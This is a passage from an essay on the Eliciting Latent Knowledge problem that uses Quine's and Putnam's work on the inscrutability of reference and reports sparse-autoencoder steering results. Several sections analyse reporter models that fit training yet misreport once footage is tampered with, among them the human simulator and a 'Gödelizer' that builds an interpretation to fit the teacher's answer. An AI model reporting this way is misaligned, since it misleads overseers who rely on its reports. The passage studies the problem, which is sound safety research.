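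That seems a good reply to a doubt about all language at once, but it does not show what a machine means by "diamond". Van Fraassen says his solution does not help anthropologists who study recordings of an unknown language. The developers of a reporter may be in a similar position, since they can ask in their own English what its words stand for, and no regress prevents them from doing so.

The owner can avoid the question by treating "The diamond is in the vault" as an ordinary English sentence and asking only whether it is true. Or the owner can treat the reporter as a foreigner whose words merely look like English. The permutation theorem then gives some reassurance, because if the foreigner's dictionary is a permutation of ours, the foreigner's "yes" is true in the same situations as ours. But the theorem doesn't rule out a foreigner who uses "diamond" for anything that looks like a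 diamond on camera.

### Is correlation enough for trust?

In *ELK Thought Dump*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski suggests a test for trusting a reporter, based on the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. The test does not mention reference. According to Nozick, a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, they would not believe it if it were false, and they would believe it if it were true.

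Demski interprets the "would" in Nozick's account in terms of conditional probability. Suppose the predictor sees someone push the first domino in a row and knows that nothing will interfere. It seems to know that the last domino will fall. Yet if someone stepped in and held up the last domino, the predictor, given the information it had, would still expect it to fall. If "would" is about such interventions, then on Nozick's account the predictor doesn't know that the domino will fall. Demski instead asks how likely the predictor is to expect the fall, given that the domino falls or given that it does not.

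Demski holds that establishing a high correlation between X and "the reporter says X" is both necessary and sufficient for trusting what the reporter says. A permutation doesn't change this correlation, because X is still true in the same situations and the reporter still says X in the same situations. A and B therefore either both pass Demski's test or both fail it.

Demski adds that a correlation can be high in training but not once the system is in use, as can happen with a human simulator.

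An average can also hide failures during use. Suppose one plan in a thousand involves tampering and the footage is reliable for all the others. A human simulator would be right about 999 plans and wrong about the one the owner most needed to reject. Correlation is sufficient only if it is high among the cases where a wrong answer would matter, and people often cannot check those cases.

### Mount Everest and the fog in London

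In *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, Reynolds (1994) argues that sentences with the same truth conditions can still differ in a way that matters. In his example, a proxy function f sends London to Mount Everest, Mount Everest to the moon, the moon to London, and everything else to itself. In the dictionary based on f, "London" refers to Mount Everest, and "is foggy" applies to whatever f assigns to a foggy thing. This dictionary translates "London is foggy" into the clumsier "f(London) is such that its f-inverse is foggy", where the f-inverse of an object is whatever f sends to that object.

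Suppose Reynolds received convincing but misleading evidence that Mount Everest had never existed, together with ordinary evidence of fog in London. He would still agree that London is foggy, but he would not agree to the clumsier sentence, because he would think "f(London)" referred to nothing. Quine held that the evidence for a translation includes the sensory stimulation that prompts people to agree to a sentence. By that standard, the two sentences are not equally good translations.

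Guaranteeing that the two sentences are true in exactly the same possible worlds does not help. We can guarantee this by stipulating that f works as described in worlds where London, Mount Everest and the moon all exist, and maps everything to itself in all other worlds. Reynolds grants that the sentences are then equivalent and says he firmly believes it. But if he stopped believing that Mount Everest exists, he would also stop believing that the two sentences were equivalent.

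Reynolds considers two repairs. One is to use stand-ins whose existence is supposed to be beyond doubt, such as numbers. But some philosophers already doubt that numbers exist, and Quine thought that experience could in principle lead us to revise even mathematics. The conclusion would also be weaker, since "London" could then refer only to London or to something of this kind. The other repair is to define f(London) as Mount Everest if Mount Everest exists, and as London otherwise. Anyone who stopped believing that Mount Everest exists would then take f(London) to be London and would still accept both sentences.

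Even if the second repair works, the sentences support different inferences. From "London is foggy", Reynolds would infer that something is London and that something is foggy. From the clumsier sentence, he would also infer that something is f(London). Reynolds credits the philosopher Alexander George with the point that this mismatch would remain even if f sent everything to itself, leaving the referents unchanged. Reynolds concedes that the mismatch does not show anything wrong with the new referents, but he thinks it blocks Quine's argument, which assumes that dictionaries are equally well supported if the resulting translations are.

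A reporter that outputs "London is foggy" never outputs the clumsier sentence. Its owner reads the short sentence, then responds to evidence about fog and draws inferences as usual. If the permuted dictionary is only a philosopher's description of the reporter, Reynolds's example does not affect any of its answers.

A permutation could affect a machine that uses the dictionary to compute its answers. Suppose forged records lead the predictor to infer, wrongly, that the egg never existed, while it still correctly places the diamond in the vault. Reporter A looks up "the diamond", gets the diamond's label, and answers "yes". Reporter B looks up "the diamond" and gets the egg's label. If labels are entries in a fixed table, the egg's label is still there, and B also answers "yes". But a differently built B might use a label only when the predictor infers that the labeled object exists. It would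 then find no referent for "the diamond" and might answer "no", in which case the owner would reject a safe plan because the predictor was wrong about the egg.

The two dictionaries in this example can agree about every possible situation while the two machines still give different answers, because the predictor can be in a state that misrepresents its situation. So when the dictionary is part of the machine, matching truth conditions are not enough to make a permutation harmless. The reporters must also give the same answers in every state of the predictor, including states in which it is wrong. A fixed set of labels ensures this, and a fallback like the one in Reynolds's second repair might too.

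### When a name changes referent between answers

Owners also combine answers. Suppose the robber is still in the vault with the diamond in the bag. The reporter answers "The diamond is in the bag" and, a minute later, "The bag is in the vault". The owner concludes that the diamond is in something that is in the vault. This inference appears to depend on "the bag" referring to the same thing in both answers.

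Williams constructs a dictionary on which it does not. He takes two complete dictionaries that agree on the truth conditions of all sentences, and divides the possible contexts of speech into two groups. He then splices the dictionaries into one that interprets every word by the first dictionary in one group of contexts and by the second in the other. Within any one context, the same original dictionary interprets all the words, so every sentence keeps its usual truth conditions.

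The spliced dictionary matches the ordinary dictionary for the reporter's first answer, and for the second it matches the earlier map q, which swaps the diamond and the bag.

| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | "The diamond is in the bag" | "The bag is in the vault" |
| Dictionary in use | ordinary | permuted by q |
| "The bag" refers to | the bag | the diamond |
| "Is in" applies to | (diamond, bag), (bag, vault) | (bag, diamond), (diamond, vault) |
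| Truth value | true | true |

Both answers are true, but "the bag" has changed its referent between them.

Williams needs this construction because the instability of names does not follow from the inscrutability of reference alone. Even if no fact settles whether "Billy" refers to the Taj Mahal or whether it refers to the Eiffel Tower, it is settled that "Billy" does not refer to both. In the same way, a name's referent might be unsettled both at noon and a minute later, while it was settled that the name had the same referent at both times. The splice rules out this possibility for anyone who accepts sentential constraints, because nothing at the level of sentences counts against the splice.

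Williams uses the result to argue against extreme inscrutability. His master argument has four premises, in which "determinately" means that a fact settles the matter:

1. Some arguments that people actually give are determinately in good logical standing.
2. Determinately, if an argument is in good logical standing, its words keep the same extensions throughout.
3. If reference is inscrutable in the extreme sense, no fact settles whether a word keeps its extension from one context to the next.
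4. If no fact settles this, no argument determinately uses words that keep the same extensions.

The first two premises imply that some arguments determinately use words that keep the same extensions. Adding the fourth implies that some fact settles whether words keep their extensions, and adding the third implies that extreme inscrutability is false.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which Williams defends with a puzzle about the time it takes to reason. "It is now 5 o'clock; so it is now 5 o'clock" has a valid form, yet if someone states the premise at five and the conclusion at six, the premise is true and the conclusion false. On the standard account, from the philosopher David Kaplan, a form is valid if it never leads from truth to falsehood within a single context. But people state the premises and conclusions of real arguments at different times. Williams thinks a valid form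 is useful to them only if nothing relevant changes between premise and conclusion, and a change in a word's extension would be relevant.

Judging the whole argument from a single context would hide the problem that Williams wants to explain. In Williams's example, a speaker says "This very second is an even number of seconds after t" and repeats it a second later. The repetition looks good from any single context, but one of the two utterances is true and the other is false.

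### False conclusions or unjustified ones?

If the reporter's answers are true, so is the owner's conclusion about the diamond, even if the reporter uses the spliced dictionary. That dictionary gives each sentence its ordinary truth conditions in every context, so if both answers are true on it, they are also true on the ordinary dictionary. On the ordinary dictionary, "the bag" refers to the bag throughout, so the conclusion follows from the answers and is true. Since the conclusion has the same truth conditions on both dictionaries, it is also true on the spliced one.

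This assumes the bag does not move between the two answers. If the robber carries it out of the vault before the owner draws the conclusion, the conclusion may be false, even with the ordinary dictionary. Specifying the time in each question removes the problem, whichever dictionary the reporter uses.

Justification is less straightforward. If no fact settles whether "the bag" keeps its referent, then on Williams's view no fact settles whether the owner's argument is in good logical standing. The owner would still have a true conclusion, but could not defend it just by pointing to the argument's form. Williams finds this consequence unacceptable. But he notes that an argument without good logical standing may have other merits, such as premises that entail the conclusion. A determined defender of inscrutability could say those merits are enough.

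The permutations are probably harmless for the owner. Whenever both answers are true, the conclusion is true as well. This depends only on the truth conditions of the three sentences, so it holds under every permuted dictionary. The owner can therefore rely on the conclusion without settling what "the bag" refers to. Williams could object that this defense is also an argument, whose words might change their referents. It could only be defended in the same way. But his objection gives the owner no reason to expect a false conclusion. Someone who accepts his master argument will reject extreme inscrutability, and can again say that the owner's words keep their referents.

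The reporter could also switch dictionaries between answers, using the ordinary table and lists for one answer and the versions permuted by q for the next. Its answers remain correct if it computes each one from a single complete dictionary. But suppose it saves time by storing the label for "the bag" from the first answer and reusing it for the second. It then looks for (bag, vault) on the permuted list, which contains only (bag, diamond) and (diamond, vault). It finds no match and falsely tells the owner that the bag is not in the vault.

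## New words, new combinations and dictionaries that are only partly permuted

The reporter that reuses a stored label makes mistakes because that label comes from one dictionary and the rest come from another. The permutation theorem doesn't cover this case, since its proof applies the same map to every name and predicate. As a reporter's vocabulary grows, its labels can stop following a single map without anyone noticing.

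### Adding "is made of carbon"

Suppose the developers add the predicate "is made of carbon", meaning pure carbon, to the language of the four-object example. Of the four objects, only the diamond satisfies it.

If the new predicate keeps this ordinary extension while the old words stay permuted, "The diamond is made of carbon" is false, because "the diamond" refers to the egg. If we also apply the permutation p to the new predicate, it applies to the egg, and the sentence is true again.

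| | All words ordinary | Only old words permuted | All words permuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the diamond" refers to | the diamond | the egg | the egg |
| "the vault" refers to | the vault | the diamond | the diamond |
| "is made of carbon" applies to | the diamond | the diamond | the egg |
| "The diamond is made of carbon" | true | false | true |
| "The vault is made of carbon" | false | true | false |
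| "Exactly one thing is made of carbon" | true | true | true |

The last sentence is true in all three columns because its only non-logical expression is the new predicate. Errors can arise only in sentences that combine old and new vocabulary, and not in all of those. Suppose the new predicate is "weighs less than a ton", which applies to everything except the vault. With only the old words permuted, "The diamond weighs less than a ton" is still true, because "the diamond" refers to the egg, which also weighs less than a ton. But "The egg weighs less than a ton" is false, because "the egg" refers to the vault.

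In general, let p be the permutation used for the old words and q the one used for the new predicate, whose ordinary extension is N. The new predicate then applies to q(a) for each a in N. A sentence applying it to an old name c is true if and only if p(|c|) is one of these objects, that is, if and only if q⁻¹(p(|c|)) belongs to N. On the ordinary dictionary, the sentence is true if and only if |c| belongs to N. The two dictionaries therefore agree about every named object only if p followed by q⁻¹ never moves a named object into or out of N. If p and q are the same, each object returns to itself, so the condition holds for every predicate. If they differ, it holds for some predicates and fails for others.

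### What keeps old and new words in step

A philosopher who is only interpreting the reporter's words can extend p to each new predicate as it comes up, but a machine with a built-in dictionary needs something in its design or training to do so.

Suppose reporter B uses permuted labels, but the developers give it a list for "is made of carbon" taken from a component that uses reporter A's ordinary labels. When asked whether the diamond is made of carbon, B looks up "the diamond", gets the egg's label, doesn't find it on the list and answers "no".

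Training the whole dictionary together would discourage this. If the training cases include "Is the diamond made of carbon?", the mismatch produces a wrong answer and a higher loss. Training can reduce the loss by changing either the old labels or the new list. It only has to make B's words consistent with one another, which doesn't require turning B into A.

Nothing in training pushes separately trained components to use the same labels. One team might train a component to answer questions about location, and another might train one to answer questions about materials, each with its own labels. Both components could answer all their own questions correctly. But the system would go wrong when someone asked whether the thing in the vault is made of carbon and it passed a label from one component to the other. A shared table of labels would prevent this. Testing on questions that need both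 components would also help, though a few might not be enough, as the example of the diamond's weight shows.

### Rules that hold however the vocabulary grows

Logic might seem to offer another way to keep the interpretations of new and old words consistent, because its rules apply to both. Murzi and Topey (2021), in *Categoricity by convention*, discuss an argument of this kind by Vann McGee. McGee points out that when we add a predicate to English, we do not have to check whether our rules of inference still work for it. He calls such rules open-ended, meaning that they hold in every possible expansion of the language.

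Open-ended rules can rule out some deviant interpretations. Suppose a language has no name for the bag, and its word "everything" covers only the diamond, the vault and the egg. Its speakers might never notice the restriction. If they add the name "the bag", the sentence "Everything is distinct from the bag" is true, because "everything" leaves the bag out. But the rule that leads from "Everything is F" to "c is F" then gives "The bag is distinct from the bag", which is false. If the rule holds for every name that could be added, "everything" cannot have this restricted range.

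But the argument does not rule out permutations. The rules of logic are valid whatever the names refer to and the predicates apply to. They hold even on the partly permuted dictionary that makes "The diamond is made of carbon" false, so we cannot use them to detect the mismatch. Murzi and Topey extend their method to arithmetic and conclude that our use of arithmetical words fixes their interpretation only up to isomorphism. Two interpretations are isomorphic if a one-to-one map between their objects preserves all the relevant relations. A fully permuted dictionary is isomorphic to the ordinary one by construction.

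A new word could help settle what the old words refer to if its own extension were fixed. If "is made of carbon" definitely applies to the diamond and not to the egg, then "the diamond" cannot refer to the egg if "The diamond is made of carbon" is true. But a defender of permutations will answer that the new word can be permuted too. Whatever would give "carbon" its ordinary extension could presumably have done the same for "diamond" already.

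Hartry Field made a similar objection to McGee's work on arithmetic, which assumed that we could add a predicate that definitely applies to the natural numbers and nothing else. Field wrote that "future magic is no less mysterious than present magic", meaning that if nothing in our use of language can fix such an extension now, we have no reason to expect that something will later.

Murzi and Topey reply that their argument requires only that a language with the new word be possible, even if nobody could speak it. Our disposition to follow a logical rule depends on the form of sentences, so it covers words we could never acquire, just as a bathroom mirror is disposed to shatter if struck on Mars even if it will never go there. This seems a reasonable defense of their conclusion about "everything", but it doesn't provide a way to fix the extension of "carbon".

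Quine's view explains why partial permutation is still an easy mistake to make. According to *Quine's Indeterminacy* (George, 2014), Quine thought it trivial that "rabbit" refers to rabbits in one's own language, and held that reference is open only when we translate someone else's words. A developer who teaches the reporter the word "carbon" will naturally take it at face value, as an English word. If the reporter's older words need an unusual translation, the developer will then be mixing two translation schemes.

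### White rabbits and flawless diamonds

New combinations of old words are safer than new words. The theorem covers every sentence the grammar can build from the permuted vocabulary, including sentences nobody has used yet. If A and B both work out answers from the parts of a question, they will agree about a new combination without further training.

The theorem does not cover all of Quine's alternatives. Besides rabbits, he suggested that "gavagai" might apply to undetached rabbit parts or to rabbit stages, momentary slices of a rabbit's life. Each rabbit has many parts and many stages, so replacing rabbits with all their parts or all their stages is not a one-to-one exchange. "There is a rabbit" has the same truth value on all three interpretations, since a rabbit is present exactly when one of its undetached parts is, and exactly when one of its stages is. But more complicated sentences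 might be true on one interpretation and false on another.

Gareth Evans used such sentences against Quine in "Identity and Predication" (1975). Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, sets out his argument about "white rabbit". Suppose "rabbit" applies to undetached rabbit parts, and a brown rabbit with one white foot runs past. Speakers would not call it a white rabbit, so the extension of "white" has to be chosen to respect that:

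- If "white" applies to all white things, the foot is both white and a rabbit part, so "There is a white rabbit" is wrongly true.
- If "white" applies only to parts of white rabbits, that sentence comes out right, but "There is a white house" is wrongly false.
- If "white" applies to parts of any white thing, white houses are no longer a problem, but the foot is a white thing and its parts count again.

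The same difficulty arises with negation. Suppose "rabbit" applies to rabbit parts and "white" applies to all white things. The brown rabbit has some parts that are white and some that are not, so "There is a white rabbit" and "There is a rabbit that is not white" are both true, although only one rabbit is present. A speaker who accepts only the second sentence is evidently not using the words this way.

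The philosopher Jerry Fodor added a case with two nouns. If "rabbit" applies to undetached parts of rabbits and "ear" to undetached parts of ears, then "Something is both a rabbit and an ear" is true, because any part of a rabbit's ear is also an undetached part of the rabbit.

These failures could give the vault's owner a wrong answer. A reporter might use "diamond" for undetached diamond parts, and interpret an adjective-noun phrase by looking for something that both words apply to. It would correctly answer "Is there a diamond in the vault?" But if the owner asked whether there was a flawless diamond in the vault, it would say "yes" even when the only diamond there had a large flaw, because most of the stone's parts are flawless.

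Quine's defender can also try changing the rule for combining words. "White rabbit" could apply to the parts of white rabbits, and "white house" to the parts of white houses. Evans conceded that he had no proof that every such proposal would fail. But he thought that a theory of meaning should be simple, and that predicates should apply to objects whose boundaries speakers respond to. Both considerations favor taking "rabbit" to apply to whole rabbits. The owner's concern is whether every affected rule has been changed, because a reporter that used the new rule for adjectives but the old rule for "both a diamond and a facet" would still make mistakes.

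### "Is this the same diamond as yesterday?"

The rabbit-stage alternative causes more problems for sentences about time than for adjectives. A stage exists only for a moment, so no stage that exists today existed yesterday. If "diamond" applies to diamond stages and "same" keeps its ordinary meaning, the answer to "Is this the same diamond as yesterday?" is always "no". Counts would also be wrong, because one rabbit that spends Tuesday in a hutch has infinitely many stages there.

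The Quinean remedy is to reinterpret "same". Williams uses temporal counterparthood, a relation that holds between two stages of one persisting thing. If "is the same as" stands for this relation, all of Tuesday's rabbit stages count as one rabbit. Today's diamond stage is "the same diamond" as yesterday's if the original stone is still there. If a robber has replaced it with another, the two stages are not counterparts and the answer is "no". So the reinterpreted question gets the same answer as the ordinary one in both cases.

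This is why Quine did not think that asking about sameness would reveal what "gavagai" refers to. To ask "Is this the same gavagai as that?", a translator must first decide which foreign expression means "same", and translating "gavagai" differently can change how "same" is translated too.

The remedy depends on choosing the right counterpart relation. Williams's formal rules don't specify whether the relation is based on similarity, causal connections or something else, and the choice could matter a great deal for a reporter. If the reporter counts two stages as counterparts whenever they look alike and sit on the same pedestal, it will wrongly answer "yes" after a robber swaps the diamond for a good fake, even though "diamond" and "same" have changed together.

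The stage reading must also reinterpret tense. On this reading, "The diamond was in the bag" is true if the present diamond stage has an earlier counterpart that was in the bag. Evans doubted that stages could handle the past tense, but Williams agrees with critics who think Evans confused "There was a rabbit that was running" with "There is a rabbit that was running". Williams finds "John read *War and Peace* yesterday" harder. John did not read the whole book at any one instant, so momentary stages with fixed properties are not enough. Williams adjusts the theory so that whether "read *War and Peace*" applies to a stage can depend on the stretch of time in question. Each new kind of sentence may require another such adjustment, whereas a single permutation handles them all.

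### Pointing, fetching and editing

Some uses of a word do not depend on the truth of a sentence. Williams imagines someone who holds up a red ball, jabs a finger into it and says "that red ball is shiny". According to extreme inscrutability, "that red ball" might just as well refer to the Taj Mahal. Williams thinks that finding this unbelievable is not enough to refute it. A defender can permute "points at" along with everything else, but the finger still touches the ball whatever the words refer to.

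The case is different if a machine uses its dictionary to decide where to point. Suppose the owner connects reporter B to a robot arm and tells B to fetch the diamond. B looks up "the diamond" and sends the egg's label to the arm. If the arm uses A's labels, it brings back the egg, even though B has answered every question about the diamond correctly. The arm has to use B's labels too, just as a new predicate does. Quine's undetached parts would cause less trouble here, because an arm that picks up an undetached part of the diamond also picks up the diamond.

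Editing can also make A and B disagree, even if they agreed about every question beforehand. Suppose an engineer deletes every entry that contains the egg's label. Before the theft, A still finds (diamond, vault) on its list and correctly reports that the diamond is in the vault. B needed the deleted entry (egg, diamond), so it now answers "no".

Engineers intervene on real language models and choose what to edit partly by its label. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers commonly label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. They can steer the model by adding c times the feature's direction to the model's internal activity, where a positive c strengthens the feature and a negative c suppresses it.

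In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) tested a feature of the small language model Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct that they had labeled "AI self-disclaimer". The texts that activated it most strongly typically began with a statement like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but...". They asked the model eight questions about its identity and collected 96 answers at each of five steering strengths.

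| Steering strength c | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Disclaimers became rarer both when the feature was suppressed and when it was strengthened. If the feature simply produced disclaimers, strengthening it should not have made them rarer. At +500, the model often wrote about being "deep in contemplation and introspection" instead. This result is hard to interpret because strong steering also damaged the text. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 passed a check for repeated phrases and varied vocabulary, compared with 89 without steering.

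The researchers found a clearer case in Gemma-2-2B-it, another small model, with a feature labeled for self-disclaimers and comparisons with humans. When they suppressed it, the share of the 36 answers containing disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, as the label would suggest. But the share in which the model spoke as a collective "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%, which nobody would have guessed from the label. Here 88.9% of the answers passed the check. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found no other such switch among the other 47 top-ranked Qwen features they screened, although steering strong enough to change Qwen's style usually also damaged its text. The experiment therefore shows that a fitting label can mislead someone who intervenes on a feature, but not how often this happens.

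One reason may be that detecting something and producing it are different functions. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) distinguishes input features, which respond to patterns in the text a model reads, from output features, which affect what it writes. One input feature responded strongly to the word "primary", but strengthening it made the model repeat "school", as if completing the phrase "primary school". In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), researchers steered a model toward "pigeon" as an example of a bird but got "American Robin" at all three strengths they tried.

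An engineer might find a feature in the predictor that is active exactly when the diamond is in the vault. A reporter could use that feature to answer every question about the diamond's presence correctly. But if the engineer suppresses the feature to see what the predictor would forecast after a theft, the forecast may not change, because the predictor may compute it from something else.

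## Readings that agree on every training case and disagree on new ones

Mismatched labels cause errors because they make a reporter's words inconsistent with one another. But a reporter can use its words consistently, answer every training question correctly, and still be wrong about the diamond once someone tampers with the camera. This resembles Quine's problem, because several dictionaries fit the same evidence. However, a fully permuted dictionary fits every sentence in every situation, while this reporter's dictionary fits only the answers that people have scored.

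### Fitting every sentence and fitting a sample

In logic, an interpretation is a domain of objects together with a dictionary for a language. Isomorphic interpretations make exactly the same sentences true. The permutation theorem covers the case where both interpretations have the same domain.

Let Γ (gamma) be the set of sentences that people approved in training. By definition, a sentence S follows logically from Γ if S is true on every interpretation that makes all of Γ true. These interpretations therefore agree about whatever follows from Γ. But if neither S nor "not S" follows, some of them make S true and others make it false.

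Suppose Γ consists of "The diamond was in the vault on Monday" and "The diamond was not in the vault on Tuesday". These sentences imply nothing about Wednesday, so Γ is true both on an interpretation where the diamond was in the vault only on Monday and on one where it was there on Monday and Wednesday. The two interpretations are not isomorphic, because "was in the vault on" applies to one stone-day pair on the first and two on the second. If we permute the first interpretation so that the egg takes the diamond's place throughout, the result also agrees with the first about Wednesday.

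### Six situations and 64 readings

Suppose only three things vary in the vault example: whether the diamond is present, whether the camera is intact, and whether the image shows a diamond. That gives eight combinations. An intact camera shows the truth, which rules out two of them and leaves six. People score the reporter only in the two where the camera is intact.

| Camera | Diamond | Image shows a diamond | Correct answer | Answer that follows the image |
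|---|---|---|---|---|
| intact (training) | present | yes | yes | yes |
| intact (training) | absent | no | no | no |
| tampered | present | yes | yes | yes |
| tampered | present | no | yes | no |
| tampered | absent | yes | no | yes |
| tampered | absent | no | no | no |

A reading of "The diamond is in the vault" assigns "yes" or "no" to each of the six situations, so there are 2⁶ = 64 readings. The two training cases fix two answers and leave four open, so 2⁴ = 16 readings fit the training. One of them is correct. Another gives the right answers for "The image shows a diamond" instead, and is wrong in two of the four tampered situations, when the diamond is present but the image doesn't show it and when the diamond is gone but the image shows it.

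Of the 15 incorrect readings, four are wrong in one tampered situation, six in two, four in three and one in all four. In each tampered situation, eight of the 16 readings give "yes" and eight give "no", so the training answers alone give no reason to expect either answer. The worst error for the owner is a false "yes", which only four of the 16 readings avoid, by answering "no" in both tampered situations where the diamond is gone.

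None of the 15 incorrect readings comes from a permutation, because a permuted dictionary gives the sentence its ordinary truth value in all six situations. The four objects in the earlier example have 24 permutations, and Putnam's method allows a different one in each situation. All 24⁶ (about 191 million) of the resulting dictionaries give the correct reading.

A strange referent does not by itself make a reporter's answers wrong. If the domain includes the camera image and a permutation swaps it with the diamond, "the diamond" refers to the image. But "is in the vault" now applies to the image exactly when the stone is in the vault, so "the diamond is in the vault" is false after a theft, whatever the image shows. Answers can also be wrong when the referent is right. "The diamond" could keep referring to the stone while "is in the vault" applied to the stone whenever the image showed a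 diamond, and the answers would then depend on the image.

### Wolves and snow

In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, Demichelis (2024) discusses an example from Marco Ribeiro and colleagues in which an image classifier confuses snowy landscapes with wolves because every wolf in its training photos stood in snow. Demichelis writes that the term "wolf" designates "snow" for such a system, which "finds itself facing the inscrutability of reference".

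Suppose each photo shows either a wolf or a husky, with or without snow, and the training photos show only wolves in snow and huskies without it. There are 16 ways to apply the label "wolf" to the four kinds of photo, and four of them fit the training photos. The label could apply to photos with a wolf, photos with snow, photos with both, or photos with at least one of the two. A correctly labeled photo of a husky in snow rules out the second and fourth readings, and one of a wolf without snow rules out the third, which leaves only the first.

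So two photos would settle which reading is correct. The classifier's confusion is a case of readings that agree on the training cases but not on new ones. Quine's thesis is about readings that no photo could distinguish, such as whether "wolf" applies to wolves or to undetached wolf-parts, because a photo of one is also a photo of the other.

Demichelis compares the classifier to Quine's linguist, who cannot tell whether "gavagai" means the rabbit, its ears, its whiskers, its head or the animal in a certain position. Further observation would rule out some of these readings. For example, if speakers say "gavagai" of rabbits in every position, the word does not mean a rabbit in one particular position. Demichelis partly allows for this, writing that the system may keep its mistake for a long time "without other elements to indicate otherwise".

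A pair of classifiers that store their results as numbers would be a closer counterpart of a permutation. One uses 0 for wolves and 1 for huskies, the other uses the reverse, and each has a table that converts its numbers to the right words. If they are otherwise the same, they print the same word for every photo, with or without snow.

### Why the human simulator fits

Developers could add tampered cases to the reporter's training, as with the husky in snow. In the plan Christiano and colleagues describe, the weak AI that operates the vault during training may sometimes tamper with a sensor, but only in ways that are extremely obvious to people. Such cases expose a reporter that simply follows the image, but not the human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude.

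Suppose each of the four tampered situations comes in two versions, one where the tampering is obvious and one where nobody can detect it. That makes ten situations and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 readings. If people know the right answer in the two intact situations and in the four with obvious tampering, all six can serve as training cases. The other four answers are still open, so 16 readings fit the training cases, as many as before. The reading that follows the image no longer fits, because it is wrong in two of the cases with obvious tampering. The human simulator is right in all six training cases, but if people trust the image whenever they detect no tampering, the simulator is wrong in two of the remaining four.

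More training cases of this sort cannot distinguish the human simulator from the direct translator, because developers choose cases that people can judge correctly, and in those cases what a person would conclude is also the right answer.

Mistakes in the labels would favor the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues point out that the simulator is in some sense the correct account of how the labels arise, since people produce them by watching footage and drawing conclusions. If people mislabeled three of a thousand training cases, a perfect human simulator would copy all three mistakes and have no loss, while a direct translator that answered correctly would incur loss on all three.

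If the training answers contain no mistakes, the direct translator and the human simulator have the same loss. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible that direct translation would be the most natural way to answer, since the predictor has already computed what is happening. They did not claim that training would produce the human simulator, but they had no argument that it would produce the direct translator, so they looked for other strategies.

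### Training as a search for any interpretation

In *For ELK truth is mostly a distraction* (November 4, 2022), the forum author ctrout describes the problem using model theory, the branch of logic that studies interpretations. The language is a formalized English, and the domain is the predictor's network. The reporter's dictionary maps English words to parts of that network. Training is a search for any dictionary that makes the human teacher's answers true.

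ctrout calls truth on some dictionary or other "model-theoretic truth" and considers it cheap, because a large network offers many dictionaries that make the same answers true. The post simplifies by treating the network as if it held neat propositions, each true or false, but ctrout doubts that the argument depends on this.

For the sake of argument, ctrout supposes that training always produces an "honest" translator, one that reports whatever the predictor's state makes true under the translator's dictionary. That dictionary can still be wrong, because it is tested only against the teacher's answers. People translating between two human languages can learn from paired phrases, but the predictor's network provides no such pairs for correcting the dictionary.

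#### Scrambled dictionaries

ctrout expects many of the available dictionaries to be "scrambled". One might map "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs. ctrout describes these dictionaries as wild permutations of the intended one and says they exploit whatever isomorphisms and spurious correlations the network contains.

That description covers dictionaries that behave very differently. Reporter B, from the earlier comparison, looks up the egg's label when someone asks about the diamond, but its lists match, so it always agrees with reporter A. If the diamond and the egg stand on neighboring pedestals in every training case, and thieves take both or neither, another reporter could answer questions about the diamond by looking up where the predictor places the egg. Its answers would be right throughout training but wrong in a new case where a thief took only the diamond. Its dictionary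 is only partly permuted, because it changes the referent of "the diamond" without changing the extension of "is in the vault" to match.

ctrout illustrates isomorphism with a model of the solar system that has lost its labels, which someone might take for a model of the atom. The example is an objection to an idea from *ELK Thought Dump*, that one could find the predictor's model of a hurricane by looking for computations whose causes and effects match those in a human's model of one. Demski had already found a different problem, which is that a system can reason backward from effects to causes, so its computation need not follow the causal order of the thing it models.

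A structural resemblance between two systems is also not enough for a permutation. A reporter that used the predictor's model of an atom in place of its model of the planets would place Mars correctly only while some electron was in the corresponding position. For its answers to stay correct, the two systems would have to correspond in every situation. A permutation guarantees this correspondence because it defines each term's new extension from its old one.

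ctrout concedes that more training answers, together with a penalty for complexity, may break scrambled dictionaries. Spurious correlations eventually fail. More answers also "probe just how exact the isomorphism is", and few things in the physical world match perfectly. This concession shows that most scrambled dictionaries are not permutations in Quine's or Putnam's sense, since no answer to any question could break one of those.

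A scrambled dictionary gets some unscored answers right because, as ctrout notes, it makes true everything that follows logically from the teacher's answers. If the teacher approved "The diamond is in the vault" and "Everything in the vault is dry", it also makes "The diamond is dry" true. But no number of answers about old plans logically implies whether a new plan will protect the diamond.

ctrout also predicts that training will abandon the intended dictionary when a scrambled one makes more of the teacher's answers true. This can happen only if the intended dictionary makes some of those answers false, which requires a mistake by the teacher or the predictor. If neither has made one, the intended dictionary already has a perfect score, and a scrambled one can at best tie. So without mistakes the argument shows that scored answers may fail to pick out the intended dictionary, but not that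 training will prefer a different one.

#### Gödelizers

More data would not help against what ctrout calls a "Gödelizer". This reporter first works out what the teacher would answer, as a human simulator does, then constructs an interpretation of the predictor's network that makes that answer true. The name comes from Kurt Gödel, whose completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has an interpretation that makes them all true.

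It is easy to construct a dictionary that makes a single answer true. Let "the diamond" refer to the 38th neuron. If the teacher would answer "yes", let "is in the vault" apply to that neuron; otherwise, let it not apply. The teacher's answer is then true whatever the neuron is doing, so a reporter that repeats it is honest by ctrout's definition, even though it uses none of the predictor's information about the diamond.

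A Gödelizer thus gives the same answers as a human simulator and fails in the same situations. When tampered footage fools the teacher, the Gödelizer's dictionary makes "The diamond is in the vault" true even though the diamond is gone, but no permuted dictionary does this. Even when the teacher is right, the Gödelizer's dictionary only has to get one sentence right, and nothing by default makes the Gödelizer use the same dictionary twice. Williams's spliced dictionary also changes from one answer to the next, but it is spliced from complete dictionaries, each of which preserves the truth conditions of every sentence.

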